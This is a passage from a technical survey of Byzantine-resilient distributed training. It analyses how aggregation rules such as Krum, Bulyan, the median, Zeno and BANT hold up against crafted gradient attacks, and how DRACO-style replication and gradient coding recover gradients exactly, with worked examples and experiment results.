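AggregaThor is a framework for training models in TensorFlow. It offers MultiKrum for weak resilience and Bulyan for strong resilience. Without attacks, Damaskinos and colleagues measured overheads of 19% for MultiKrum and 43% for Bulyan relative to ordinary TensorFlow. They also had to fix a security hole in TensorFlow, which allowed any machine in the cluster to run operations on any other. A Byzantine worker could use this to overwrite the model's parameters, and no aggregation rule could have prevented it.

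### The experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the one-coordinate attack on two image classifiers. One, with about 80,000 parameters, learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other, a convolutional network with about a million parameters, sorted the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They compared Krum with the medoid, which is the received vector with the smallest sum of distances to the others, and with minimum-diameter averaging. They used only 11 workers for minimum-diameter averaging because its search over subsets takes a lot of computation.

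| Task | Rule | Honest + Byzantine workers | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack in the first 50 rounds only | Krum, medoid | 30 + 27 | Ineffective models, no recovery by round 1,000 |
| MNIST, attack in the first 50 rounds only | Minimum-diameter averaging | 6 + 5 | Recovered |
| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Krum | 21 + 18 | Accuracy down 33% at round 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Medoid | 21 + 18 | No useful model |
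| CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Minimum-diameter averaging | 6 + 5 | Accuracy preserved |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, attack throughout | Bulyan with Krum | 30 + 9 | Same accuracy as averaging the honest gradients |

Minimum-diameter averaging did well on CIFAR-10 only because the steps were small. When the initial step size rose from 0.1 to 0.5, it failed like the others. In the MNIST test with nine Byzantine workers out of 39, Krum and the medoid produced ineffective models with an initial step size of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training was needlessly slow. Without an attack, Bulyan trained almost as fast as averaging once batches reached 24 images for MNIST or 36 for CIFAR-10.

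The MNIST result best fits the argument, since 50 rounds of attack were enough to spoil the following 950. But the experiments measured accuracy, not the gradient, so they did not show that training had converged to a bad stationary point. Although they show that Krum can fail badly, its theorem probably did not apply in these conditions. For 57 workers and f = 27, η is about 209, so even with batches of 83 images, the true gradient would have to be about 23 times as long as the typical noise in one image's gradient to meet the theorem's condition.

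El Mhamdi and colleagues write that a single Byzantine worker can ruin any of the earlier rules, but at least 23% of the workers were Byzantine in every attack they report. They tested Bulyan against the attack it was designed to stop, but did not test it against an attack designed to defeat it.

### Does closeness in each coordinate give a good model?

An attack on Bulyan can use all the coordinates at once. In the example with a million parameters, the attacker can spread the displacement of length 10 evenly, so that each coordinate is off by only 0.01. This satisfies the strong condition, but the distance from the honest mean is still 10.

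With 39 workers, nine of them Byzantine, and normally distributed noise, such an attack would largely succeed. The nine identical vectors have the lowest Krum scores, so the server selects all of them and 12 honest ones. At a given coordinate, the attacker's value is the median unless at least 11 of the 12 honest values lie below it. Bulyan therefore outputs exactly the attacker's value at about 59% of the coordinates. The update is at least 7.7 away from the honest mean, whose error is only about 1.8. The attacker also chooses the sign of the shift at each coordinate, and can repeat the shift every round so that small biases add up.

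Strong resilience prevents the attacker from concentrating its influence on a few parameters, which may matter most in practice. A single weight that jumps by a thousand times the normal amount can wreck a network that would tolerate small errors in every weight. But the bad region of the loss need not lie along a coordinate axis, and the condition only weakly limits errors in other directions.

Damaskinos and colleagues describe the aim of strong resilience as reaching a state that training without Byzantine workers could also have reached. The formal condition covers only one round, and no theorem in either paper connects it to the final model. Such a theorem would be hard to prove, because on a non-convex loss even a small difference early in training can lead to a different minimum. That minimum isn't always worse. The *Supplementary proofs* note that a mildly wrong vector can help training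 escape a poor local minimum, and that an attacker needs enough computing power to explore the loss in order to craft a reliably harmful one.

### Performance on unseen data

A model with a low training loss may still do badly on new examples. The difference between its population loss and its training loss is the generalisation error, which convergence theorems for a fixed dataset do not bound. A common way to bound it is through uniform stability. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any example by at most ε, and its expected generalisation error is then also at most ε. Ye and Ling applied uniform stability to training without a central server when some workers are Byzantine in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks* (2024). *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient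 Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extended the analysis to workers with different kinds of data.

For training with a server, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, prove upper bounds and, in some cases, lower bounds that match them. They consider aggregation rules whose squared distance from the honest mean is at most κ times the honest vectors' largest variance in any direction. Each honest worker has m examples, the loss is convex and smooth, and no example's gradient is longer than C. After T rounds with step size γ ≤ 1/L, training is ε-uniformly stable with

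ε = 2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)).

The second term in the brackets shrinks as workers collect more data, but √κ does not. With 39 workers and f = 9, √κ is at least 0.65 for any rule, while the second term is 1/30,000 if each worker has a thousand examples.

An attacker can cause such instability even with three workers and a single parameter x. Suppose the loss on a training example z is zx, so its gradient is z. One honest worker has only examples with z = 1 and the other only examples with z = −1, so the mean of the honest gradients is zero. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which in one dimension averages the n − f values with the smallest variance. The Byzantine worker sends 2, the server averages 1 and 2, and x moves by 1.5γ in every round. If a single example changes from 1 to 0, the attacker notices the change in the honest worker's gradient and sends an enormous number instead. The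 server discards it and averages the two honest values, so x barely moves. Changing one training example therefore produces a very different model, although the √d leeway plays no part when there is only one parameter.

Boudou and colleagues generalise this example to show that SMEA's instability is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f ≥ n/3. Under data poisoning, where bad workers follow the protocol but corrupt their data before training starts, the instability falls to order f/(n − f), because these workers cannot adapt their attack during training. The gap is surprising because the known guarantees on training loss are the same for both kinds of attack. It is also a reason to require cryptographic proof that workers computed their gradients from data they had committed to in advance, since this limits a Byzantine attacker to data poisoning.

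Bulyan tolerates fewer than n/4 Byzantine workers out of n. When fewer than n/3 are Byzantine, it is an open question how much more generalisation error Byzantine attacks can cause than data poisoning. In a simulation with 15 workers, a Byzantine attack caused more error than the worst data poisoning for every number of Byzantine workers f from 1 to 7. But for small f, the best lower bound on the error from Byzantine attacks is only of order f/(n − 2f), which is within a constant factor of the error from poisoning. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Boudou and colleagues have only upper bounds, so they have not proved that Byzantine attacks are worse. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) studies models in which workers share part of the network, and directly bounds the gradient of the honest workers' population loss.

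Privacy noise can make generalisation worse or better, as Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. A little noise spreads out the honest vectors and gives the attacker more room to interfere, so the generalisation error rises. But the attack in the three-worker example works only if the attacker can tell that one training example has changed. Once the noise is large enough to hide that change, adding more makes training more stable and the generalisation error falls.

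## Fall of Empires: requiring the update to point the right way

A bound on the error in each coordinate, such as Bulyan's, does not guarantee that an update lowers the loss. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that bounding the aggregate's distance from the true gradient is not enough, because a vector can be close to the gradient and point the opposite way. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the aggregate is −0.1, the error is only 0.2, but the server steps in a direction that increases the loss. An attacker can reverse the update most easily near a stationary point, where the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the permitted error may not.

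They propose a requirement on direction instead. Let Q be the population loss, and let every honest vector have expectation g = ∇Q(x). An aggregation rule with output R tolerates Byzantine workers if, whatever they send,

⟨g, E[R]⟩ ≥ 0.

The coordinate-wise median and Krum can both violate this condition.

### Reversing the median

Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1. This is an honest worker's value, so it lies within the honest range, but the attackers have made the server choose the only honest value whose sign is opposite to that of the honest mean.

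The theorem on the median generalises this example to n = 2f + 1 workers. At each coordinate, the attackers place all their values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite to the sign of the true gradient. If the gradient is positive there, the median is the smallest honest value. According to the theorem, the attackers can make the inner product negative if |g[j]| < s/√(h − 1) at every coordinate j, where s is the standard deviation of an honest value at a coordinate. For 25 workers and f = 12, the limit is 0.29s.

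As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The mean is 0.01 and s is about 0.1, so the condition holds, but no honest value is negative, so the attackers cannot make the median negative. The argument works if s stands for the expected standard deviation within the sample of h honest values, which is only about 0.03 here.

With normally distributed noise, the attack is stronger than the theorem suggests. The smallest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67s below the mean, so the attackers can reverse any coordinate where the gradient is smaller than that. Five attackers among 25 workers can reverse coordinates where the gradient is below about 0.31s, and two can do so where it is below 0.11s. The attack therefore doesn't need almost half the workers, but with fewer attackers it works only closer to a stationary point.

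An attack that reverses the update may limit the model's accuracy without ruining it. If Q(x) = ½x², the gradient is x, and 12 attackers among 25 workers can push x uphill only while |x| is below 1.67s. Farther out, the median points downhill again, so on this simple loss the attack creates an error floor, with x settling about 1.67s from the optimum.

### Reversing Krum

An attacker can't use extreme values against Krum, because Krum selects a vector for its closeness to others. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with mean 0.217, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, each score is the sum of the four smallest squared distances:

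| Value | Score |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (three workers) | 0.0244 |
| 0 | 0.0304 |
| 0.02 | 0.0436 |
| 0.14 | 0.1060 |
| 0.26 | 0.1440 |
| 0.38 | 0.2160 |
| 0.5 | 0.4320 |

Krum returns −0.1. Each false value is identical to two others, so only its distances to 0 and 0.02 add to its score. If the attackers had sent −1 instead, each false value would have scored 2.04 and Krum would have returned 0.14.

The theorem on Krum covers n = 2f + 3 workers. Write ḡ for the honest mean, and let all f attackers send −εḡ for some ε > 0. The theorem assumes that every honest vector is within ‖ḡ‖ of ḡ, and that any two honest vectors are at least ε‖ḡ‖ apart. Each vector has h − 2 neighbours. For a false vector, h − 4 of these are copies of itself and the other two are honest vectors at a distance of at most (2 + ε)‖ḡ‖, so its score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖ḡ‖². Every neighbour of an honest vector is at least ε‖ḡ‖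 away, so an honest vector scores at least (h − 2)ε²‖ḡ‖². Krum therefore picks a false vector if

h > 2(2 + ε)²/ε² + 2.

For ε = 1, this requires at least 21 honest workers, and for ε = 0.1, at least 885. Xie and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the toy example, with only six honest workers, confirms this.

### The experiments

The attacks also worked on a real task with far fewer workers. Xie and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50 images. After training had progressed somewhat, they replaced a random subset of the gradients in each round with −ε times the mean of the remaining honest ones. They used 12 Byzantine workers against the median and 11 against Krum, the most that each rule permits.

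| ε | Median, f = 12 | Krum, f = 11 | Krum picks a false vector when ‖g‖ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Failed | Withstood the attack | 0.14σ |
| 1 | Not reported | Failed | 1.6σ |
| 0.5 | Not reported | Failed | 2.2σ |
| 0.1 | Failed | Failed | 3.0σ |
| 0 | Stopped making progress | Not reported | – |
| −10 | Withstood the attack | Not reported | – |

The values in the last column are calculated roughly rather than measured. If the noise is spread over many parameters, squared distances are close to their averages. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2σ², so an honest vector's 12 nearest neighbours give it a score of at most 24σ². Let D be the average squared distance between a false vector and an honest one. A false vector's 12 nearest neighbours are ten identical copies and two honest vectors, so it scores about 2D, and Krum picks it when D < 12σ². The limits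 in the table follow from D = (1 + ε)²‖g‖² + (1 + ε/7 + ε²/14)σ². A longer reversed vector does more damage in one step, but Krum picks it only nearer to a stationary point.

When ε = 0, 12 workers send zeros, so the median at a coordinate is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If the gradient there is negligible compared with symmetric noise, the signs all match about once in 4,096 rounds, so the server barely moves the parameters.

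Earlier experiments missed these weaknesses because they used less suitable attacks. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but scaled it to a large length. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers with wrong labels, whose gradients probably fall on both sides of the honest ones.

Since 44% or 48% of the workers were Byzantine, the tests do not show how either rule fares against only a few attackers. The calculation suggests that a few may be enough to mislead Krum. If one of 25 workers sends −0.1ḡ and the gradient is small, the squared distance from its vector to each honest vector is about σ², while the squared distance between honest vectors is 2σ². Krum with f = 1 then picks the false vector whenever ‖g‖ is below roughly 0.9σ.

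### Whether the attacks refute Krum's guarantee

*Fall of Empires* claims to prove that its attacks can succeed even when the assumptions and theorems of the earlier papers hold, but this is not true of Krum. Krum's definition of (α, f)-resilience already requires a strictly positive inner product, which is a stronger condition than the new definition's. Krum meets this requirement whenever ησ < ‖g‖ (with the slightly larger constant that the corrected proof needs), so an attacker can reverse the update only where that noise condition fails.

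The theorem's own assumptions ensure that it fails. Two independent honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2σ², and the theorem puts them at least ε‖ḡ‖ apart. Since E‖ḡ‖² is at least ‖g‖², it follows that σ² ≥ ε²‖g‖²/2. From the formula for η, η² ≥ 2h, and the theorem needs h > 8/ε². Together these give

η²σ² ≥ hε²‖g‖² > 8‖g‖²,

while the noise condition requires η²σ² to be below ‖g‖². In the smallest case that the theorem covers for ε = 1, with 39 workers and f = 18, η²σ² is at least 6,800 times ‖g‖².

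In a more careful remark, Xie and colleagues argue that bounded distances are not enough, without disputing the earlier guarantees. The attacks show how little Krum's noise condition covers. With 25 workers and f = 11, Krum's guarantee applies only when ‖g‖ exceeds about 60σ, while the reversal attack works when ‖g‖ is below about 3σ. Between these values, Krum has no guarantee, but this attack fails.

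### What the new definition lets through

A server that always outputs zero satisfies the new definition, although Yin and colleagues use it as an example of a method that learns nothing. The median has the same problem in practice at ε = 0, when the attackers send zeros. If the noise is symmetric, the expected median still points slightly in the right direction, so the required inequality holds, but training stops.

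The definition also doesn't limit the update's length, so it allows a rule that multiplies the honest mean by a million, or by a number that the attackers choose. It also allows arbitrarily large random errors, as long as they average to zero. Xie and colleagues justify their condition by saying it at least keeps the loss from increasing in expectation, but this ignores the γ² term in the descent inequality.

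Krum's (α, f)-resilience closes both gaps, and Roberts and Smyth need only two of its consequences. For some constant K, in every round

⟨E[R], ∇Q⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖∇Q‖² and E‖R‖² ≤ K·E‖G‖²,

where G is an honest stochastic gradient. In a simple case of their assumptions, E‖G‖² ≤ B‖∇Q‖² + C for constants B and C. If the step size γ is at most (1 − sin α)/(LKB), the descent inequality becomes

E[Q(xₜ₊₁)] ≤ Q(xₜ) − (γ/2)(1 − sin α)‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² + (γ²/2)LKC.

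The expected loss therefore falls whenever ‖∇Q‖² exceeds γLKC/(1 − sin α). Reducing γ can make this threshold arbitrarily small, which is why training converges.

It is hard to find a rule that meets the stronger requirement near a stationary point. The reversal attacks show that neither the median nor Krum does so when the noise persists. The server has more information to use if it holds some trustworthy data of its own.

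### Testing updates on the server's own data

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already proposed a defence that checks directly whether each vector lowers the loss. After receiving the workers' vectors, the server draws a small random sample of data. With Qᵣ as the average loss on this sample, a vector u gets the score

Qᵣ(x) − Qᵣ(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖².

The first two terms estimate how much a step along u lowers the loss, and the last penalises long vectors. The server discards the b lowest-scoring vectors, where b is at least f, and averages the rest. A false vector survives only if it scores at least as well as some honest one, so the method needs just one honest worker. However, the method does not cover attackers who can predict which sample the server will draw.

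The theorem for Zeno bounds the average squared gradient norm by a term of order 1/√T plus

2(b − f + 1)(n − f)σ²/(n − b)².

This second term is an error floor, equal to 0.25σ² with 20 workers and b = f = 12. If the server sets b = 12 but only eight workers are Byzantine, the floor rises to about 1.9σ². Xie and colleagues say convergence is as fast as in training without faults, but this holds only until training reaches the floor.

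Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trial and Trust* that the theorem's proof is also faulty. The server used the sample to choose among the vectors, so the new parameters depend on it. The expected loss on that sample therefore does not equal the population loss at the new parameters, but the proof assumes it does.

The mistake matters in practice because the theorem's bound does not depend on the sample size, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a single example is enough in theory. Suppose each example z is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the loss is ½(x − z)², so the best x is 0. One honest worker sends the exact gradient, and two attackers send vectors that would move x to 1 and −1, respectively. Whichever example the server draws, one attacker's update fits it perfectly. With b = 2 and a small enough ρ, the server follows that attacker, and x jumps at random between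 1 and −1 forever. According to the theorem, the average squared gradient should shrink to zero here, because the honest gradient has no noise. A larger sample makes such overfitting less harmful.

Zeno did well in experiments even with a sample of only four images, although the attacks were not designed to exploit this weakness. When 12 of 20 workers training on CIFAR-10 sent copies of a single reversed gradient, Zeno was the only rule tested that avoided divergence. The others were the average, the median and Krum, none of which is designed for a Byzantine majority.

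Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, turn the check into an explicit inner-product test for asynchronous training, where the server updates the model as soon as any worker reports. The server keeps a gradient v computed on its own validation data. It rescales each incoming vector u to the length of v and accepts it if

γ⟨v, u⟩ − ρ‖u‖² ≥ −γδ,

where δ is a tolerance. Since the two vectors have equal lengths, this means that the cosine of the angle between them must be at least ρ/γ − δ/‖v‖². With the experimental settings γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². Once ‖v‖ drops below about 0.31, the threshold is below −1 and the server accepts every vector, even an exact reversal of v.

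The convergence theorem avoids this case by assuming that ‖v‖² stays above a positive constant. Its bound is also almost uninformative. A vector can pass the test only if ρ/γ is at most 1 + δ/‖v‖², and under that restriction the bound on the average squared gradient norm is never less than half the maximum the theorem already assumes for that quantity.

In practice the test was useful far from a stationary point. With ten workers, eight of which sent −10 times their gradients, Xie and colleagues still made reasonable progress on CIFAR-10, and did much better than by training on the server's 2,500 validation images alone. However, the server rejected about half of the honest gradients, probably because noisy gradients in a large model are nearly at right angles to one another, so many honest ones narrowly miss the threshold.

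Molodtsov and colleagues propose BANT, which avoids Zeno's error by accounting for the limited size of the trial data. The server weights each vector by how much it lowers the loss on a fixed trial set, and ignores any vector that raises it. Part of each weight carries over from earlier rounds, so an honest worker keeps some influence after one bad gradient. For convex trial losses, the bound on the average squared gradient norm has a floor with two terms, one from the differences between honest workers' data and one that shrinks roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of trial examples. Gradient noise contributes a term proportional to the step size γ, so it vanishes as γ approaches zero.

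The researchers tested BANT on electrocardiograms from five hospitals, using 100 recordings from a separate public collection as the trial set. In one test, four of the five hospitals sent −0.5 times the honest gradient, so a plain average would have been −0.2 times that gradient, pointing the wrong way. They measured detection of atrial fibrillation by the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. BANT scored 0.946, compared with 0.953 without an attack. Zeno fell from 0.921 to 0.102, and FLTrust, another method that relies on trusted data at the server, fell from 0.952 to 0.061. BANT's F1 score, which balances precision and sensitivity, dropped more sharply than its main score, from 0.830 to 0.676.

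## DRACO: exact recovery of the gradient by replication

Every defence described so far has to separate false vectors from honest ones that differ because of noise, so an attacker can send false vectors that pass for noisy honest ones. Chen and colleagues' *DRACO* removes the differences between honest vectors by having the server assign each training example to several workers. Honest workers then return the same gradient for that example, so any disagreement means at least one gradient is false.

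Write v₁, …, v_B for the gradients of the B examples in a round's whole batch, whose loss is the objective here. A scheme has three parts: an assignment of examples to workers, an encoder with which worker j turns its gradients into a single vector zⱼ, and a decoder D that the server applies to the n vectors it receives. A Byzantine worker can add any error eⱼ to its vector. The scheme tolerates f Byzantine workers if

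D(z₁ + e₁, …, zₙ + eₙ) = v₁ + … + v_B

for all possible gradients and all errors, provided that at most f of the errors are non-zero.

This recovery is exact, so the parameters after each round are the same as they would have been without an attack. Any convergence theorem for attack-free training still applies, as does anything known about how the final model performs on new data. Unlike Krum's guarantee, exact recovery holds in every round and not just on average, needs no bound on the noise, and still applies at a stationary point. The server can also use the sum in any training algorithm, such as an accelerated or quasi-Newton method, whereas a rule like the geometric median needs a new convergence proof for each.

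Exact recovery does not protect against bad data. If an attacker has mislabelled some of the examples, the recovered gradient still includes their contribution.

### Why each gradient needs 2f + 1 copies

Chen and colleagues prove that at least 2f + 1 workers must compute each gradient, however cleverly they encode their results. Suppose only 2f workers compute the gradient v of some example, and split them into teams A and B of f workers each. Now compare two situations:

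- The gradient v is 1. Team A is Byzantine and sends what it would honestly have sent if v were −1.
- The gradient v is −1. Team B is Byzantine and sends what it would honestly have sent if v were 1.

In both situations, the server receives the messages for −1 from team A and the messages for 1 from team B. The other workers never compute v, so their messages are also the same. The decoder therefore returns the same answer both times, although the correct sums differ by 2. With fewer than 2f copies, the teams are smaller and the same argument applies.

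Replication makes exact recovery inefficient on large clusters. Because each gradient is computed 2f + 1 times, n workers process only as many different examples as n/(2f + 1) workers would in ordinary training. If 10% of the workers may be Byzantine, a cluster of any size processes fewer different examples than five workers would in ordinary training.

### The repetition code

The simplest scheme that needs no more than 2f + 1 copies divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. Each worker in a group computes the same gradients and sends their sum. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning sums.

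With 15 workers and f = 2, there are three groups of five. If the batch has 15 examples, each group handles five of them, so each worker computes five gradients instead of one. Suppose the model has a single parameter and the correct gradient sums for the three groups are 7, −2 and 4. In the worst case, both attackers are in the same group and send the same false value, say −100. If they are in the first group, the server receives 7, 7, 7, −100 and −100 from it, picks the majority value, 7, and gets the correct total of 9.

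A third attacker in the first group would win the vote, and the three could then set the total to any value. Three attackers placed at random would all land in the same group only 6.6% of the time, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Safety depends on the size of each group. The text of *DRACO* mentions 2f + 1 groups, but the assignment matrix and decoder use groups of 2f + 1 workers. Five groups of three would not be safe here, because two attackers in the same group could outvote its one honest worker.

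To take the vote, the server goes through a group's vectors once, keeping one candidate and a counter. A vector equal to the candidate raises the counter by one, and a different vector lowers it by one. When the counter is at zero, the next vector becomes the candidate. If more than half of the vectors are equal, the last candidate is the majority vector. Voting takes time proportional to the number of workers, while Krum's running time grows with the square of that number.

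### The cyclic code

The repetition code requires n to be a multiple of 2f + 1. The cyclic code avoids this requirement by arranging the gradients in a circle. With f = 2, worker 1 computes gradients 1 to 5, worker 2 computes gradients 2 to 6, and so on around the circle. Each worker sends one weighted sum of its five gradients. No two workers send the same sum, so the server cannot use a majority vote.

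Instead, the server relies on relations between the messages. Chen and colleagues choose the weights, which are complex numbers, from a Fourier matrix so that 2f particular combinations of the n messages equal zero whenever all the workers are honest, whatever the gradients are. The decoder has three steps:

1. It computes these 2f combinations. The honest contributions cancel, so only the attackers' errors remain.
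2. It takes the inner product of each combination with a random vector, which gives 2f numbers, and solves a small system of equations to find which workers introduced the errors.
3. It discards those workers' messages and combines the rest, with suitable weights, into the sum of all the gradients.

This works with probability one, because step 2 misses an error only if the error is orthogonal to the random vector. But Chen, Su and Xu's attacker, who knows the server's random bits, could choose such an error. The repetition code uses no randomness, so it withstands this attacker.

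### Speed and accuracy in experiments

Chen and colleagues compared both codes with the geometric median and with plain averaging on 45 Amazon cloud machines. In each round, one, three or five randomly chosen workers sent either −100 times their gradient or a vector with −100 in every coordinate. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and judging whether film reviews were positive.

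DRACO converged in every test. On CIFAR-10 with reversed gradients, the repetition code reached 88% accuracy 4.2 to 5.5 times as fast as the geometric median, which never reached 90%. The largest speed-up was 19-fold, on the film reviews. The two attacks tested were crude, and the choice of attack affects the geometric median much more than DRACO, whose decoder returns the same sum whatever the attackers send.

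The table shows the average time per round for three larger image classifiers, with five workers sending the constant vector. Each time is the total for computing gradients, communication, encoding and decoding.

| Network | Averaging | Repetition code | Cyclic code | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 30 s | 68 s | 75 s | 254 s |
| VGG-19 | 7 s | 19 s | 24 s | 87 s |
| AlexNet | 26 s | 46 s | 60 s | 303 s |

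For ResNet-152, replication raised the time for computing gradients from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds, but communication took 39 seconds anyway. Computing the geometric median alone took 212 seconds. DRACO's advantage thus depends on the geometric median being slow, and it would probably have been much smaller against the coordinate-wise median. Replication would also slow training by a larger proportion on a cluster with a faster network.

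The slow network also explains why the time to reach 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 15 workers barely rose as f increased from 1 to 7, even though at f = 7 every worker computes the gradients for the whole batch.

### When honest copies differ

Replication requires the server to assign each example to several workers, so it cannot be used in most federated learning. The five hospitals that tested BANT, for instance, could not have used DRACO without sharing patients' recordings.

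The vote also requires honest workers to return the same vector, down to the last bit. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Computing a gradient involves a huge number of such additions.

Rounding differences can let the attackers win the vote. Suppose the three honest workers in the example send 7.0000001, 7.0000002 and 7.0000003, and then the two attackers send −100. No two honest values match, so the one-pass vote ends with −100 as its candidate. If the server also checked for a majority, it would find none and have no gradient to use.

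Whether this happens depends on the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, where a machine repeats its own results, from reproducibility, where different kinds of machine produce identical results. Common software offers a deterministic mode, but this does not make results reproducible. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that two generations of graphics processor may add numbers in different orders, and that their matrix units round differently in ways the manufacturer does not document. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that NVIDIA does not promise bitwise reproducibility across architectures for any routine in cuDNN, its neural network library. The *DRACO* experiments largely avoided the problem by using the same type of cloud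 machine for all workers in a test.

Tiny differences undermine the guarantee of an identical model, though they hardly affect a convergence theorem. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial parameters can lead to a vastly different final model.

One solution is to treat vectors as equal if they differ by less than some tolerance. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted processor recomputes gradients in rounds that the untrusted worker cannot predict, and stops training if the discrepancy is too large. *TAO* (2025) narrows a dispute to a single operation and compares the discrepancy with a theoretical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose, a committee votes on whether the discrepancy is larger than those usually seen in practice. But an attacker can shift the result by up to the tolerance in every round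 undetected, so the guarantee becomes a bound on the error instead of exact recovery. This bound should be much smaller than the gradient noise, which is still a large improvement on Krum or the median.

The alternative is to make the arithmetic reproducible. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that performs operations in the same order on all hardware. It added about 60% overhead when training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA A100. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and also fixed the order of the training data and the way random numbers are drawn. Anyone can repeat a training step on an NVIDIA processor, an ordinary computer or an Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit.

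*CertiSum* (2026) describes a method for training with four-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than training in the common 16-bit format. The method checks when the processor's own additions are exact in any order, and switches to slower exact routines only where they are not.

### Adding copies only after a disagreement

Detecting a false gradient takes fewer copies than correcting it. Among f + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so if they all agree, they are correct. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, therefore start with f + 1 copies and request f more only if the first ones disagree. A majority vote among the 2f + 1 copies then gives the correct gradient and exposes at least one Byzantine worker, whom the server excludes. Such disagreements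 can occur in at most f rounds, so over a long run the average is close to f + 1 copies per gradient, roughly half as many as DRACO uses.

Workers can also send combinations of gradients. In an example with three workers and f = 1, each worker computes two of the three gradients and they send

c₁ = v₁ + 2v₂,  c₂ = −v₂ + v₃,  c₃ = −v₁ − 2v₃.

The server can compute the total v₁ + v₂ + v₃ in three ways: as c₁ + c₂, as −(c₂ + c₃) or as (c₁ − c₃)/2. If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the honest messages are 5, 1 and −7, and all three formulas give 6. If worker 3 sends −9, they give 6, 8 and 7. The server can detect the error but can't identify the worker responsible, so it has each worker compute its missing gradient as well.

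This scheme still recovers the gradient exactly in every round, but a disagreement delays the round while workers compute the extra copies. The saving also depends on the Byzantine workers staying the same. If the attacker can take over different machines in each round, it can still cause a disagreement every time after the culprits are excluded.

### Letting the server settle disputes

The scheme in *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) needs at most f + 1 copies, because the server computes up to f gradients itself. The lower bound of 2f + 1 does not apply because its proof assumes that the server gets information about the gradients only from the workers.

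The server again divides the workers into groups whose members compute the same gradients. If two members of a group report different sums, the server asks both for the sum over the first half of their examples. They must disagree on at least one half, so the server picks a half on which they disagree and splits it again. It eventually reaches a single example on which the two disagree, computes that gradient itself and excludes whoever was wrong. The server repeats this until the remaining members agree. At least one of them is honest, so their sum is correct.

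With 15 workers and f = 2, there are five groups of three, and each worker computes three gradients instead of five for a batch of 15. For a batch of 1,500, settling all disputes takes up to 38 exchanges between the server and workers, but the replies total only about 300 bits if each number has 16 bits.

The server sometimes has to compute at least f gradients itself. Suppose three workers, two of them Byzantine, agree on everything except v₁ and v₂. Worker 1 reports v₁ = 1 while the others report 2, and worker 2 reports v₂ = 7 while the others report 3. If the server computes v₁ and gets 2, it can identify worker 1 as Byzantine, but it still can't tell whether worker 2 or worker 3 reported the wrong value for v₂.

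Extra copies reduce the number of gradients the server must compute. With f + u copies, that number is at most f/u, rounded down. For f = 5, the server may have to compute five gradients with six copies, one with eight, and none with 11, the number DRACO uses. *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments* (2024) extends the method to workers whose shares of the data overlap only partly by comparing groups of workers instead of individuals.

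The method requires the server to hold the data, be able to compute gradients and wait for the exchanges to finish. It is also sensitive to rounding. Hofmeister and colleagues assume that gradients take values from a finite set and that sums are exact. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the server could exclude an honest worker because its result differed from the server's in the last bit.

Arun and colleagues use a similar procedure to check whole training runs. Several providers each do the entire run, and the client gets the correct result if at least one is honest. When two results differ, a referee compares short fingerprints of their saved models to find the first training step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If each provider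 saves 20 checkpoints, it repeats less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. However, the providers do not share the work as DRACO's workers do, so adding more of them does not speed up training.

### Checking only some rounds

Gupta and Vaidya also propose a much cheaper version, in which the server normally uses a single copy of each gradient and checks for false ones only with probability q in each round. On average, the share of computed gradients that go into updates is at least

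1 − q · 2f/(2f + 1).

For f = 2 and q = 0.1, this is 92%, compared with 20% for DRACO.

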